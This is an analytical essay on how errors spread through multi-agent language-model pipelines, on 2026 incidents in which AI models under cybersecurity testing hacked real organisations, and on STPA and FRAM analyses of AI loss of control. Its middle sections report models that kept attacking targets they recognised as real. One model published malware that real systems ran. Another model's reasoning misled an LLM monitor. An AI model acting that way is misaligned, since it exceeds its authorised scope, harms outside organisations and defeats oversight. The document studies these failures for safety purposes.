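A driverless car's perception software sends labels and positions as separate signals, but language models mostly send each other prose. A sentence may contain a fact, its source and how certain it is, and the next model can repeat the fact and leave out the rest.

A summary can leave out a qualifier as easily as the clinic's summary of a patient's chest pain left out a fact. For example, if "the coating probably withstands 200°C" becomes "the coating withstands 200°C", the next model can recommend the coating for an oven. Rare omissions add up over a long chain. If each hand-off preserves a qualifier 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it remains after five hand-offs is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent.

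Later models can also treat a weak claim as established even when no earlier model has shortened it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from a forecasting experiment. Several models worked on a question in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. In another case, the models discussed a question and criticised each other's answers, but the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

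### Counting the failures

Several later papers rely on MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on one task. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of these systems running, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These are grouped into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

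*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives percentages for most of the 14 failure modes. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3 per cent of failures. This includes going ahead with an ambiguous task without asking for clarification (6.8 per cent), ignoring another agent's input (1.9 per cent) and withholding information (0.8 per cent). Incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result, accounts for 9.1 per cent. The paper presents these as figures for its own agents, but they may repeat those of Cemri and colleagues, so they don't count as a replication.

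The 0.8 per cent for withheld information is the closest figure to a rate for lost qualifiers, but it is probably too low, because a labeller notices a missing qualifier only by comparing the summary with its source text. The labels are also uncertain, since experts annotated about 150 of the records and a language model labelled the full set. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models asked to explain a failure can disagree about its cause even when given the correct answer.

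The taxonomy also includes component failures, such as an agent that disobeys its task specification (11.8 per cent), so the total is not a count of component interaction accidents.

Cemri and colleagues, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models will not be enough, because a badly organised group of capable individuals can still fail. This is plausible, but a 2025 count of failures can't establish what later models will do. For example, a model that asked about every ambiguous instruction would remove one of the 14 kinds of failure.

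### How errors grow in different arrangements

Dividing a task among several agents may look like adding backups. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains why it usually isn't: the agents work on different parts, so the result is right only if every part is right. With ten parts, each right 95 per cent of the time, and independent errors, the chance of a correct result is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

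If a coordinating model catches three quarters of the errors and has them corrected, each part is wrong 1.25 per cent of the time, and the chance that all ten parts are right rises to 0.9875¹⁰, or about 0.88.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured how errors changed with and without checks between agents. Errors grew by 4.6 per cent when agents worked separately and nothing checked their results, but fell by 22.7 per cent on average when an orchestrator, a model that directs the others, cross-checked their reasoning before combining it. The largest reduction, 31.4 per cent, was on a financial task whose structured numbers made checking easier.

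*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a much larger contrast, apparently from the same study, with error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. These factors cannot be ratios of task failure rates. The study reports that centrally coordinated agents succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, so they failed 53.7 per cent. If that were 4.4 times a single agent's failure rate, the single agent would fail on about 12 per cent of tasks, and independent agents, at 17.2 times that rate, would fail on 210 per cent. The factors must count something else, perhaps errors within a run, and they don't mean that independent agents cause 17 times as many accidents.

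Both sets of figures support cross-checking, but it is hard to predict how much a given pipeline would benefit. The scaling study fitted a statistical model to 180 configurations. According to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, that statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results on data it was not fitted to, and it does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task's size.

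### Checkers with the same blind spots

The calculation with the coordinator assumed that the coordinator catches the same share of every kind of error, which is doubtful when the worker and the checker are similar models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They found that errors are correlated, more strongly between accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture.

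This measure matters most when a second model answers the question from scratch and a program compares the two answers. The program flags answers that differ, so it misses a mistake that both models make. Replacing both models with better ones should reduce errors, but the comparison may then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

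The paper concludes that no way of combining the models' answers without outside help would recover the right one, but a test of majority voting is not enough to establish that. Disagreement between the models could still be used to decide which questions need a person. Suppose the system accepted an answer only when all 15 models agreed, and sent every other question to a person. A wrong answer could get through only where all 15 were wrong, which happened on 1.6 per cent of questions. This would take up the person's time, since one dissenting model would be enough to hold up an answer.

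Some errors that models seem to share are errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same answer marked wrong. In six of these, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. These seven questions were the most extreme cases, so they don't explain the general pattern of models agreeing on wrong answers, but a researcher who measures that agreement should check the key first.

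Models' forecasting errors show a similar correlation, and measuring it doesn't depend on an answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events raise the correlation by making everyone wrong in the same direction, but they do this for human forecasters too. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

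The effect on a pair of checkers is easy to calculate. Suppose each misses a share *m* of the worker's errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The chance that both miss a given error is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each misses 10 per cent, one checker alone lets through 100 errors in 1,000. Adding the second gives:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
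| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

An independent second checker stops 90 of the 100 errors that the first one missed. At a correlation of r = 0.5 it stops 45, because the number it stops is proportional to 1 − r. The 0.77 from the forecasting study shouldn't be used as r here, because it describes the size and direction of errors in probabilities, not whether a checker missed an error.

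*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus among models to address the failures that Cemri and colleagues describe. On these figures, a different kind of check may be more useful than another model, even if it covers less. For example, a program that multiplies the dose by the number of times a day doesn't miss errors for the same reasons a language model does.

### Complexity and coupling

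By Perrow's criteria, most pipelines of language models are closer to complex than linear. Several agents often run on the same underlying model, so one flaw can affect them all. Operators get indirect information, since a faulty run can end without an error signal. Nobody fully understands how a learned model produces its output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that interaction between agents can make known failures more common and create new ones. Complexity also depends on the design, so three models in a row, each reading only the previous one's output, are more linear than ten models in an open discussion.

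It is less clear whether a pipeline is tightly coupled. A model acts on its input within seconds, usually before any person has read it, and one wrong statement can enter every later prompt. Those are good reasons to call the pipeline tightly coupled. But a computer can also hold a message for a week, easily repeat a step or switch to another supplier's model, so much of the tight coupling is a choice that designers made for speed. It is unavoidable only where the pipeline acts on an outside process that can't be paused, or where nobody can undo the action, such as when an email has been sent or a patient has swallowed a tablet.

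Designers can loosen the coupling in several ways:

- hold irreversible actions in a queue until a person approves them
- save each intermediate output, so that someone can restart from a point before the error
- let a model return "unknown" without stopping the whole run
- limit how many agents read each message

Some evidence supports the last of these. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* summarises studies which found that moderately sparse communication worked best, because it slowed the spread of errors but still let useful information through. When researchers planted faulty agents, systems with hierarchical oversight also held up better than flat discussions. However, an orchestrator adds a risk that Perrow would recognise, because every message now passes through one model, and if that model is wrong, everything downstream is wrong too.

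Slack in a system also helps only if someone can use it. Several AI companies learned this in 2026, when their models went wrong over a period of hours during tests and nobody intervened.

### The test incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment, and found six runs in which a model attacked a real target.

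Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular, a company that tests AI models before release, built the environments for all these tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed these breaches and some disclosed by OpenAI were the same issue.

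Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single model, so no error passed from one language model to another during the tests. Instead, Anthropic gave the models a false description of their environment. The task was to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic assumed that the test machines had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until late July.

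Irregular's second wrong assumption was that a company name its engineers had chosen was fictional. The name matched a real domain, as Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains. Irregular describes the internet access as unintentional but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

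Lahav's explanation suggests a component failure, because an isolation control does nothing until someone configures it. "Misunderstanding" suggests that the two companies were working to different specifications, like the two engineers in the clinic who each defined "dose". Both could be true if Irregular left the controls off because nobody had told it clearly that they had to be on.

The accounts also conflict on the number of test scenarios involved. Irregular attributes the issue to one, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Anthropic's count is more credible because its account goes through the incidents one by one, while Irregular's mainly concerns one of them. Irregular adds that the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and Anthropic reports that its prompts did not limit where the model could look. Both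 can be true, since an instruction to look in one place does not forbid looking elsewhere.

### Who was responsible for the boundary

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular names anyone whose job was to test the network boundary before a run began. In STPA's terms, no controller was checking the constraint that a model must not reach real systems. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have verified the internet connections beforehand and monitored the logs live. It is treating the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible when two organisations share a duty.

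Meta's public statement put the error on Irregular. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual behaviour, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. These are the right questions for a control structure, since a company that hands a model to a contractor still decides what the contractor may do with it. Google reported less about the boundary. It said that it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests, and Irregular said that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

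The shared supplier made matters worse, as Perrow describes, because one contractor's mistake affected four developers running what looked like separate safety tests. Information about the mistake also spread slowly. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had already notified the relevant developers in late July. Google had decided that its case did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*).

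The runs at Anthropic lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. The logs held the evidence, but these tests consist of simulated attacks, so their logs are full of suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong. According to an estimate by Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The feedback was therefore not in a form that would let a supervisor pick out the rare run with an incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

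### The models' own conduct

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic partly withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. It also identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model discounts evidence that its targets are real, and the other was recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic now regrets using what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

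In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted it from different points in the record and varied the evidence it received. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false prompt therefore explains only part of its behaviour.

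Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued the attack. It went ahead much less often in reruns that added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that stating plainly which systems were in scope would have helped. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic first reported as an encouraging sign, but the model kept attacking in most reruns.

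Anthropic then built a simulated test with similar features. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The models' outputs correctly described the test as a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems. The difference between the models is still evidence against Irregular's view that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour.

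Google does not regard its case as misalignment and reports that Gemini stopped by itself all three times, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, but it had already gained access when it stopped. Anthropic's experience with its research model is a reason for caution, because a model that stops once may not stop in a rerun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the Anthropic incidents. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

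Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That makes the open connection a necessary cause, and it was also the easiest cause to remove. The models' conduct was a cause too, at least where a model had good evidence that its target was real and continued anyway.

One finding does concern a failure between two models. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, some of which are language models that read another model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have caught all the main incidents except the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. A monitor can therefore repeat another model's mistake after reading its explanation, even if the two models have nothing else in common. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to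 identify a real system when Anthropic showed them the same tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding reasoning. A monitor might also do better if it judged the raw outputs before reading the explanation.

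## Trials of STPA on AI systems

In the 2026 test incidents, nobody was responsible for checking the network boundary before a run began. An analyst who drew a control structure beforehand might have noticed this, but that is easy to say in hindsight. Several groups have applied STPA to AI systems without starting from a known accident, which is a fairer test of the method.

### Two medical systems and an image generator

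*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses systems that learn in very different ways. One is a linear regression model, among the simplest kinds of model, that developers in the Netherlands are designing to warn doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Another is software for an artificial pancreas that researchers in Canada are developing. The software uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to work out how much insulin each patient needs, and gives the dose without anyone's approval. The paper also covers text-to-image models, which some artists use to draft storyboards.

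Rismani followed the steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and the other two reviewed the results. The sources were uneven. For the sepsis model, Rismani had one meeting with its developers and a published paper. The analysis of the insulin software drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the analysis of the image models drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

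The analysis produced nine control structures, three for each system. Most cover data collection and model building as well as the model's use, because developers choose the data and the design but can't directly set what a model learns. Many of the causes therefore lie between teams. For example, the people who build an image model often use a dataset that another group collected earlier, and no feedback passes between them.

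The sepsis alarm shows why an analyst has to know how people will use a model before drawing it in the control diagram. The alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it is in effect a command, and the software controls the doctor. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. The alarm could be as accurate as its developers promised and still contribute to a misdiagnosis because a doctor trusted it too much.

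Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. It adds losses such as the loss of creativity or diversity, lets a component be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and adds loss scenarios in which a model's abilities change faster than its safeguards. These changes are fairly small. Leveson and Thomas already let stakeholders name any loss and describe components with both roles, and Leveson's pacemaker example concerns a change in use that invalidated an old analysis. PHASE is probably most useful for its prompts and worked examples, which remind analysts to look for changes that happen far more often with AI.

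Some entries also break the handbook's rules. "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient" appears as a hazard, although it describes one person's mistake rather than a state of the whole system.

Rismani checked the hazards against published research and with experts. This shows that the hazards are plausible, but if experts already knew about them and earlier papers had already described them, it doesn't show that STPA found anything new. Nobody applied a second method to the same systems or compared the results with later events.

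### An aircraft with a neural network at the controls

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis that preceded the flight. Ryan Bowers belonged to the test squadron, and John Thomas is one of STPA's developers.

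The analysts assumed that the neural network could give any command at any time, and examined whether the safeguards around it would be adequate. They did not try to explain the network itself. The network controlled only how hard the aircraft pulled up or pushed down, how fast it rolled, and how much thrust it used. A flight computer kept each command within a permitted range and disconnected the network if the aircraft went outside set limits of speed or altitude. A remote pilot could also disconnect it at any time.

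The analysis found three weaknesses:

- The flight computer limited each command separately, so it could not stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands. It also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could make the aircraft swing back and forth more and more widely.
- The team could not easily change the limits that triggered automatic disconnection. To test the mechanism, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
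- The remote pilot could see that "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the network was in control.

The first of these is a component interaction hazard, because it could occur even if every command were within its limits and the flight computer worked as designed. The last resembles the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island.

All three weaknesses are in the ordinary software and displays around the network. Treating the network as completely unpredictable worked well here because so little passed between it and the aircraft. An agent that can write programs or send email can do far more, so the same assumption would help analysts less.

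The work took 11 days in three sessions, including training. By then the design was fixed, so the team had to compensate for some weaknesses with test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call "heavy handed". They judge STPA effective at finding new hazards, but report no flight data to confirm the three findings.

### Choosing tests for language models

At Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Schulker used STPA to decide which tests a language-model system needs. He compared the unsafe control actions for his military question-answering system with the kinds of measurement researchers had published. Some measurements were unrelated to the losses he wanted to prevent. For some of those losses, such as a leak of information or access by an unauthorised person, he found no useful measurement in the research. His comparison dates from January 2024, so this gap may have narrowed,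 but working back from a loss is a sensible way to find what a set of tests leaves out.

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) builds on his work for the Pentagon's test office and covers language models that look up documents before answering. Charnetzki and Pomales report that even experts found it slow and very difficult to list hazards from scratch, and that long lists can overwhelm the managers who set priorities. They therefore prepared six standard scenarios, mostly about misuse, poor answers and misplaced trust. For a fictional intelligence application, they rated each scenario's technical risk and its effect on the mission. Only one scenario, in which a poor answer goes unnoticed, was rated high on both.

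The ratings add a ranking, which STPA lacks. But using the same six scenarios for every system is close to using a checklist, and loses much of what STPA gains from analysing each system's own control structure. In the invented clinic, the scenario "a poor answer goes unnoticed" would correctly describe the tripled prescription but wouldn't lead anyone to the two definitions of "dose".

### What counts as losing control

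Much of the concern about advanced AI is about *loss of control*, a phrase people use in several senses. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to connect these senses through STAMP in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*. In their account, control is lost when a system goes outside the safety constraints that its controller is meant to keep it within. They give prompts about what AI could change in each part of a control loop: the controller's decision rule, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and the actuators.

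This definition is broad enough to include the clinic's tripled prescription, even though the software would be easy to switch off. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The broad definition lets engineers study small and large cases with one method, but findings about the small cases may not apply to the large ones.

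The prompts cover one simple control loop in a system already in use. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or controllers that combine people and AI. They also leave aside whether anyone should build or deploy more capable systems.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that develops AI and lets a coding agent work on the company's own software. The paper adds a time limit to the definition of loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

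The company is a composite, with controls drawn from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, their reports on particular models, and legislation. Carlucci and colleagues assume that common safeguards are in place, such as restricted computing environments, monitoring, and human approval before the agent's code is added to the company's. They use three methods to identify the risks that remain.

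Their first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is used to find gaps in a written description of how a system is supposed to run. The analyst lists every controller with its control actions and feedback, and records anything the description omits instead of filling the gap with a reasonable guess. This avoids the assumed duties that weakened Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk.

AI companies publish no single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one. It covers 15 controllers: five AI models, four automated security mechanisms and six human roles. They found about 50 places where the description was incomplete, inconsistent or possibly inadequate. Some concern capacity, for example whether people can review code as fast as agents produce it.

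The published documents describe the checks on an agent in some detail, but contain much less about who sets the rules for those checks. Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere
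- reporting incidents to the regulator

A California law requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so it is surprising that outsiders can't find out who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have someone in each role without naming them publicly, so their findings cover only what outsiders can verify.

They also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table of controllers weakens this claim, because it lists a senior safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The real, narrower gap is that nobody named can pause a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

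### Commands that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The company's code is the controlled process. They identified eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
- Its output joins the company's code without an effective independent check.
- Monitoring data reaches people only after automated filtering.
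- The safeguards don't match the model's abilities or independence.
- The agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The agent acts faster than people can notice and respond.
- The agent influences the tests or data that people use to judge it.
- Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

From these they derived 22 unsafe control actions. The one they discuss most is a safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This can happen without any part breaking, if the team knows what to do but has to wait for approval, or if the warning reaches them late.

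In the published accounts, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, but some tasks last hours or a day. If the monitors examined an eight-hour task only after it finished, a person would not see an action taken at the end of the first hour until about seven and a half hours later. Automated filters can block some actions immediately, without waiting for human review.

The links between unsafe actions and hazards need another check. The list links the late stop command to three hazards, but not to the most obvious one, an agent that acts faster than people can respond. It also links stopping an agent that is working normally to a mismatch between safeguards and abilities, although stopping it would not cause one. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had already found a missing link in the STPA handbook's own examples, so such errors are probably common. They are easy to correct,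 but an engineer who searched the list for causes of the hazard about fast-acting agents would miss the late stop command.

A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios for these actions, and a separate copy grouped them into 35 general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and that the list is incomplete.

The diagram's simplicity is a larger problem for a study of AI pipelines. In the gap analysis, the company's AI models monitor the agent, filter the monitors' warnings and review code. The STPA analyses this pipeline mainly as two human controllers and one agent. It includes the other models within larger control loops, so its diagram can't show how a mistake would pass from one model to the next.

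### How safeguards can weaken together

The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts from activities instead of controllers. Hollnagel assumes that people and systems never do a job exactly the same way twice, and that this variation is normally harmless and often necessary. The analyst asks whether several ordinary variations could combine to produce a dangerous outcome, an effect Hollnagel calls resonance.

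The analyst describes each activity, or *function*, by up to six aspects. For code review they might be:

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | A proposed change to the code |
| Output | A decision to accept or reject it |
| Precondition | The automated tests are running |
| Resource | The reviewers' time |
| Control | The company's rules for review |
| Time | The date of the next release |

Functions are coupled when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. The analyst follows these couplings to see what happens when several functions are near the edge of their acceptable range at once.

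Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. Four are daily activities: developers assign work to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors examine what the agent did. Two background functions provide the computers and set the company's policies. The policy function controls all four daily activities, so a change there can weaken every safeguard at once.

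They describe how this could happen over several months. Staff grant exceptions to the access rules so that people can finish their work. They remove warnings that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows, but the rules for reviewing them stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make all of them under the same pressure for speed and with the same growing trust in the agent.

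Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there are four safeguards, and each misses one problem in ten, independently of the others. The share of problems that all four miss is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If small adjustments raise each miss rate to two in ten, the share becomes 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000. Someone who audits one safeguard would see its miss rate double, while the rate for the whole system has risen sixteenfold.

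Rasmussen and Snook had already described this kind of drift. The FRAM analysis adds a specific reason to expect several safeguards to drift in the same direction, and a place to look for that drift.

It also describes three other ways in which working safeguards could become less effective:

- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
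- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, and then look for what the explanation led them to expect.

One of the model's simplifications is hard to reconcile with its main finding. Carlucci and colleagues leave reviewers' time out of the diagram because they treat it as always available, yet they explain drift by a growing number of changes competing for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because it is clearly wrong for an AI agent. The method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

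### What would confirm these findings

No operational data confirmed any of the results on the coding agent. FRAM in particular is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how they are supposed to work. Nobody outside the companies can tell from this analysis whether the safeguards are drifting, or how strongly an agent's explanation influences reviewers. The researchers therefore present their findings unranked, as candidates for a company to check.

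A company could do so with records it probably already has, such as the number and age of exceptions to its access rules, the number of code changes per reviewer, and how long it takes to respond to warnings. If exceptions and workload rose over a year while reviewers caught fewer planted errors, that would support the account of drift. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of these figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

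The incidents that AI companies disclosed from July 2026 allow a rough comparison, although they happened in security tests, not everyday coding. Slow approval was probably not the main problem in Anthropic's runs, which lasted for hours. The type of loss scenario in which a signal is lost among routine data is a closer match, but this is weak evidence, because almost any incident will fit at least one of 35 general types.

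The finding about explanations is more specific. Anthropic later saw something similar when a model's written reasoning misled the language model monitoring it. This supports the general idea, but the FRAM analysis was about human reviewers, who may respond differently.

Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is true but sets a low standard, because a good security audit would also include checking who owns each policy. A company could test whether these methods add anything to an ordinary audit by having one team use each approach on the same system, then comparing both teams' findings with the following year's incidents.

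The trials compare as follows:

| Trial | System analysed | Data used | What was new | Checked against events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Sepsis alarm, insulin software, text-to-image models | Meetings, interviews, a workshop, published research | Control structures for developing a model as well as using it | No; experts and published research only |
| Bowers and Thomas | Uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network | The real design and test plans, with STPA training for the team | Safeguards analysed on the assumption that the network could do anything | No flight data reported for the findings |
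| Schulker | Software that answers questions about military orders | The proposed use and published measurements | Unsafe actions matched to available tests | No |
| Charnetzki and Pomales | Language models that look up documents | Published research and a fictional use | Six standard scenarios, with ratings | No |
| Barrett and colleagues | A simple control loop containing AI | Research on loss of control, and an example about an intelligence agency | Prompts for finding causes of lost control | None reported |
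| Carlucci and colleagues | A composite AI company's coding agent | Public documents and legislation | Controls without named owners; safeguards that weaken together | No |

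## Which assumptions of the method hold for learned components

Carlucci and colleagues report that STPA "required little adaptation" when they applied it to a coding agent. This shows that an analyst can complete the steps, but not that the assumptions behind them hold for the agent. Carlucci and colleagues also expect that other analysts using the same sources would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

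*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a good argument for using the method on AI, which is that engineers can't make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. Suppose a police force uses a model to predict crime, and the developers adjust it to remove bias. Officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next model. Changing the model doesn't change the officers' habits, but an analyst can include those habits in the system being analysed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, also relies mainly on Leveson's work to criticise a narrowly technical view of safety.

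Dobbe thinks it would be "naive" to expect these methods to apply straightforwardly. AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to write good process models and control structures for them. How much this matters depends on which of STPA's assumptions a given system breaks.

### Components have specifications

An ordinary program usually comes with a document that defines correct behaviour. A trained model comes with test scores and a training objective, which defines what training rewarded. Suppose the invented clinic's extractor gets 99 per cent of test prescriptions right, and then records the wrong drug for a real patient. Whether this is a component failure depends on the extractor's specification, which perhaps nobody wrote. The error is a component failure if the specification is "record the drug the doctor named", but if it is "99 per cent accuracy", the extractor has met it and any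 harm is a component interaction accident.

This is a bigger problem for classifying accidents than for STPA. In STPA, a control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard, so the analyst can identify one without deciding whether the model broke its specification. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, likewise separates a system's purpose from the harm it may do while achieving it. In one of her examples, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn, while its safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force anyone driving at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. She objects to AI developers treating a system as safe because it does what they intended.

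The missing specification causes more trouble when engineers have to show that the model obeys its constraints. For ordinary software, engineers use formal verification and comprehensive testing, with stricter techniques where the risk is greater. Khlaaf points out that this approach assumes the design determines the function, whereas a learned model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

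Engineers can still test the model, but a test is only a sample. If the extractor makes no errors on 400 test prescriptions, its true error rate could easily be 0.75 per cent, because

0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so an extractor that bad would pass about one such test in 20. At that rate, 10,000 prescriptions would contain about 75 errors. Even this estimate assumes that the test prescriptions resemble the real ones.

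Khlaaf's proposed solution is the *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. It comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets. She would extend it to other AI systems by recording the application, the people involved, the interfaces, the groups at risk of discrimination and the assets to protect. Each intended use would get its own risk assessment, just as aviation authorities certify a particular design rather than aircraft in general.

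Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion from a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck. Dobbe wants the manufacturer either to ensure that the system can detect such predictable situations or to restrict the vision system to places where its errors can't create a hazard.

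A language model is harder to restrict than a car, which can check whether it is on a highway. A program can't easily check whether a request falls within "routine prescriptions", because patients and doctors can phrase requests in so many ways. Khlaaf's risk index multiplies a hazard's likelihood by its severity, but she leaves open how to estimate the likelihood.

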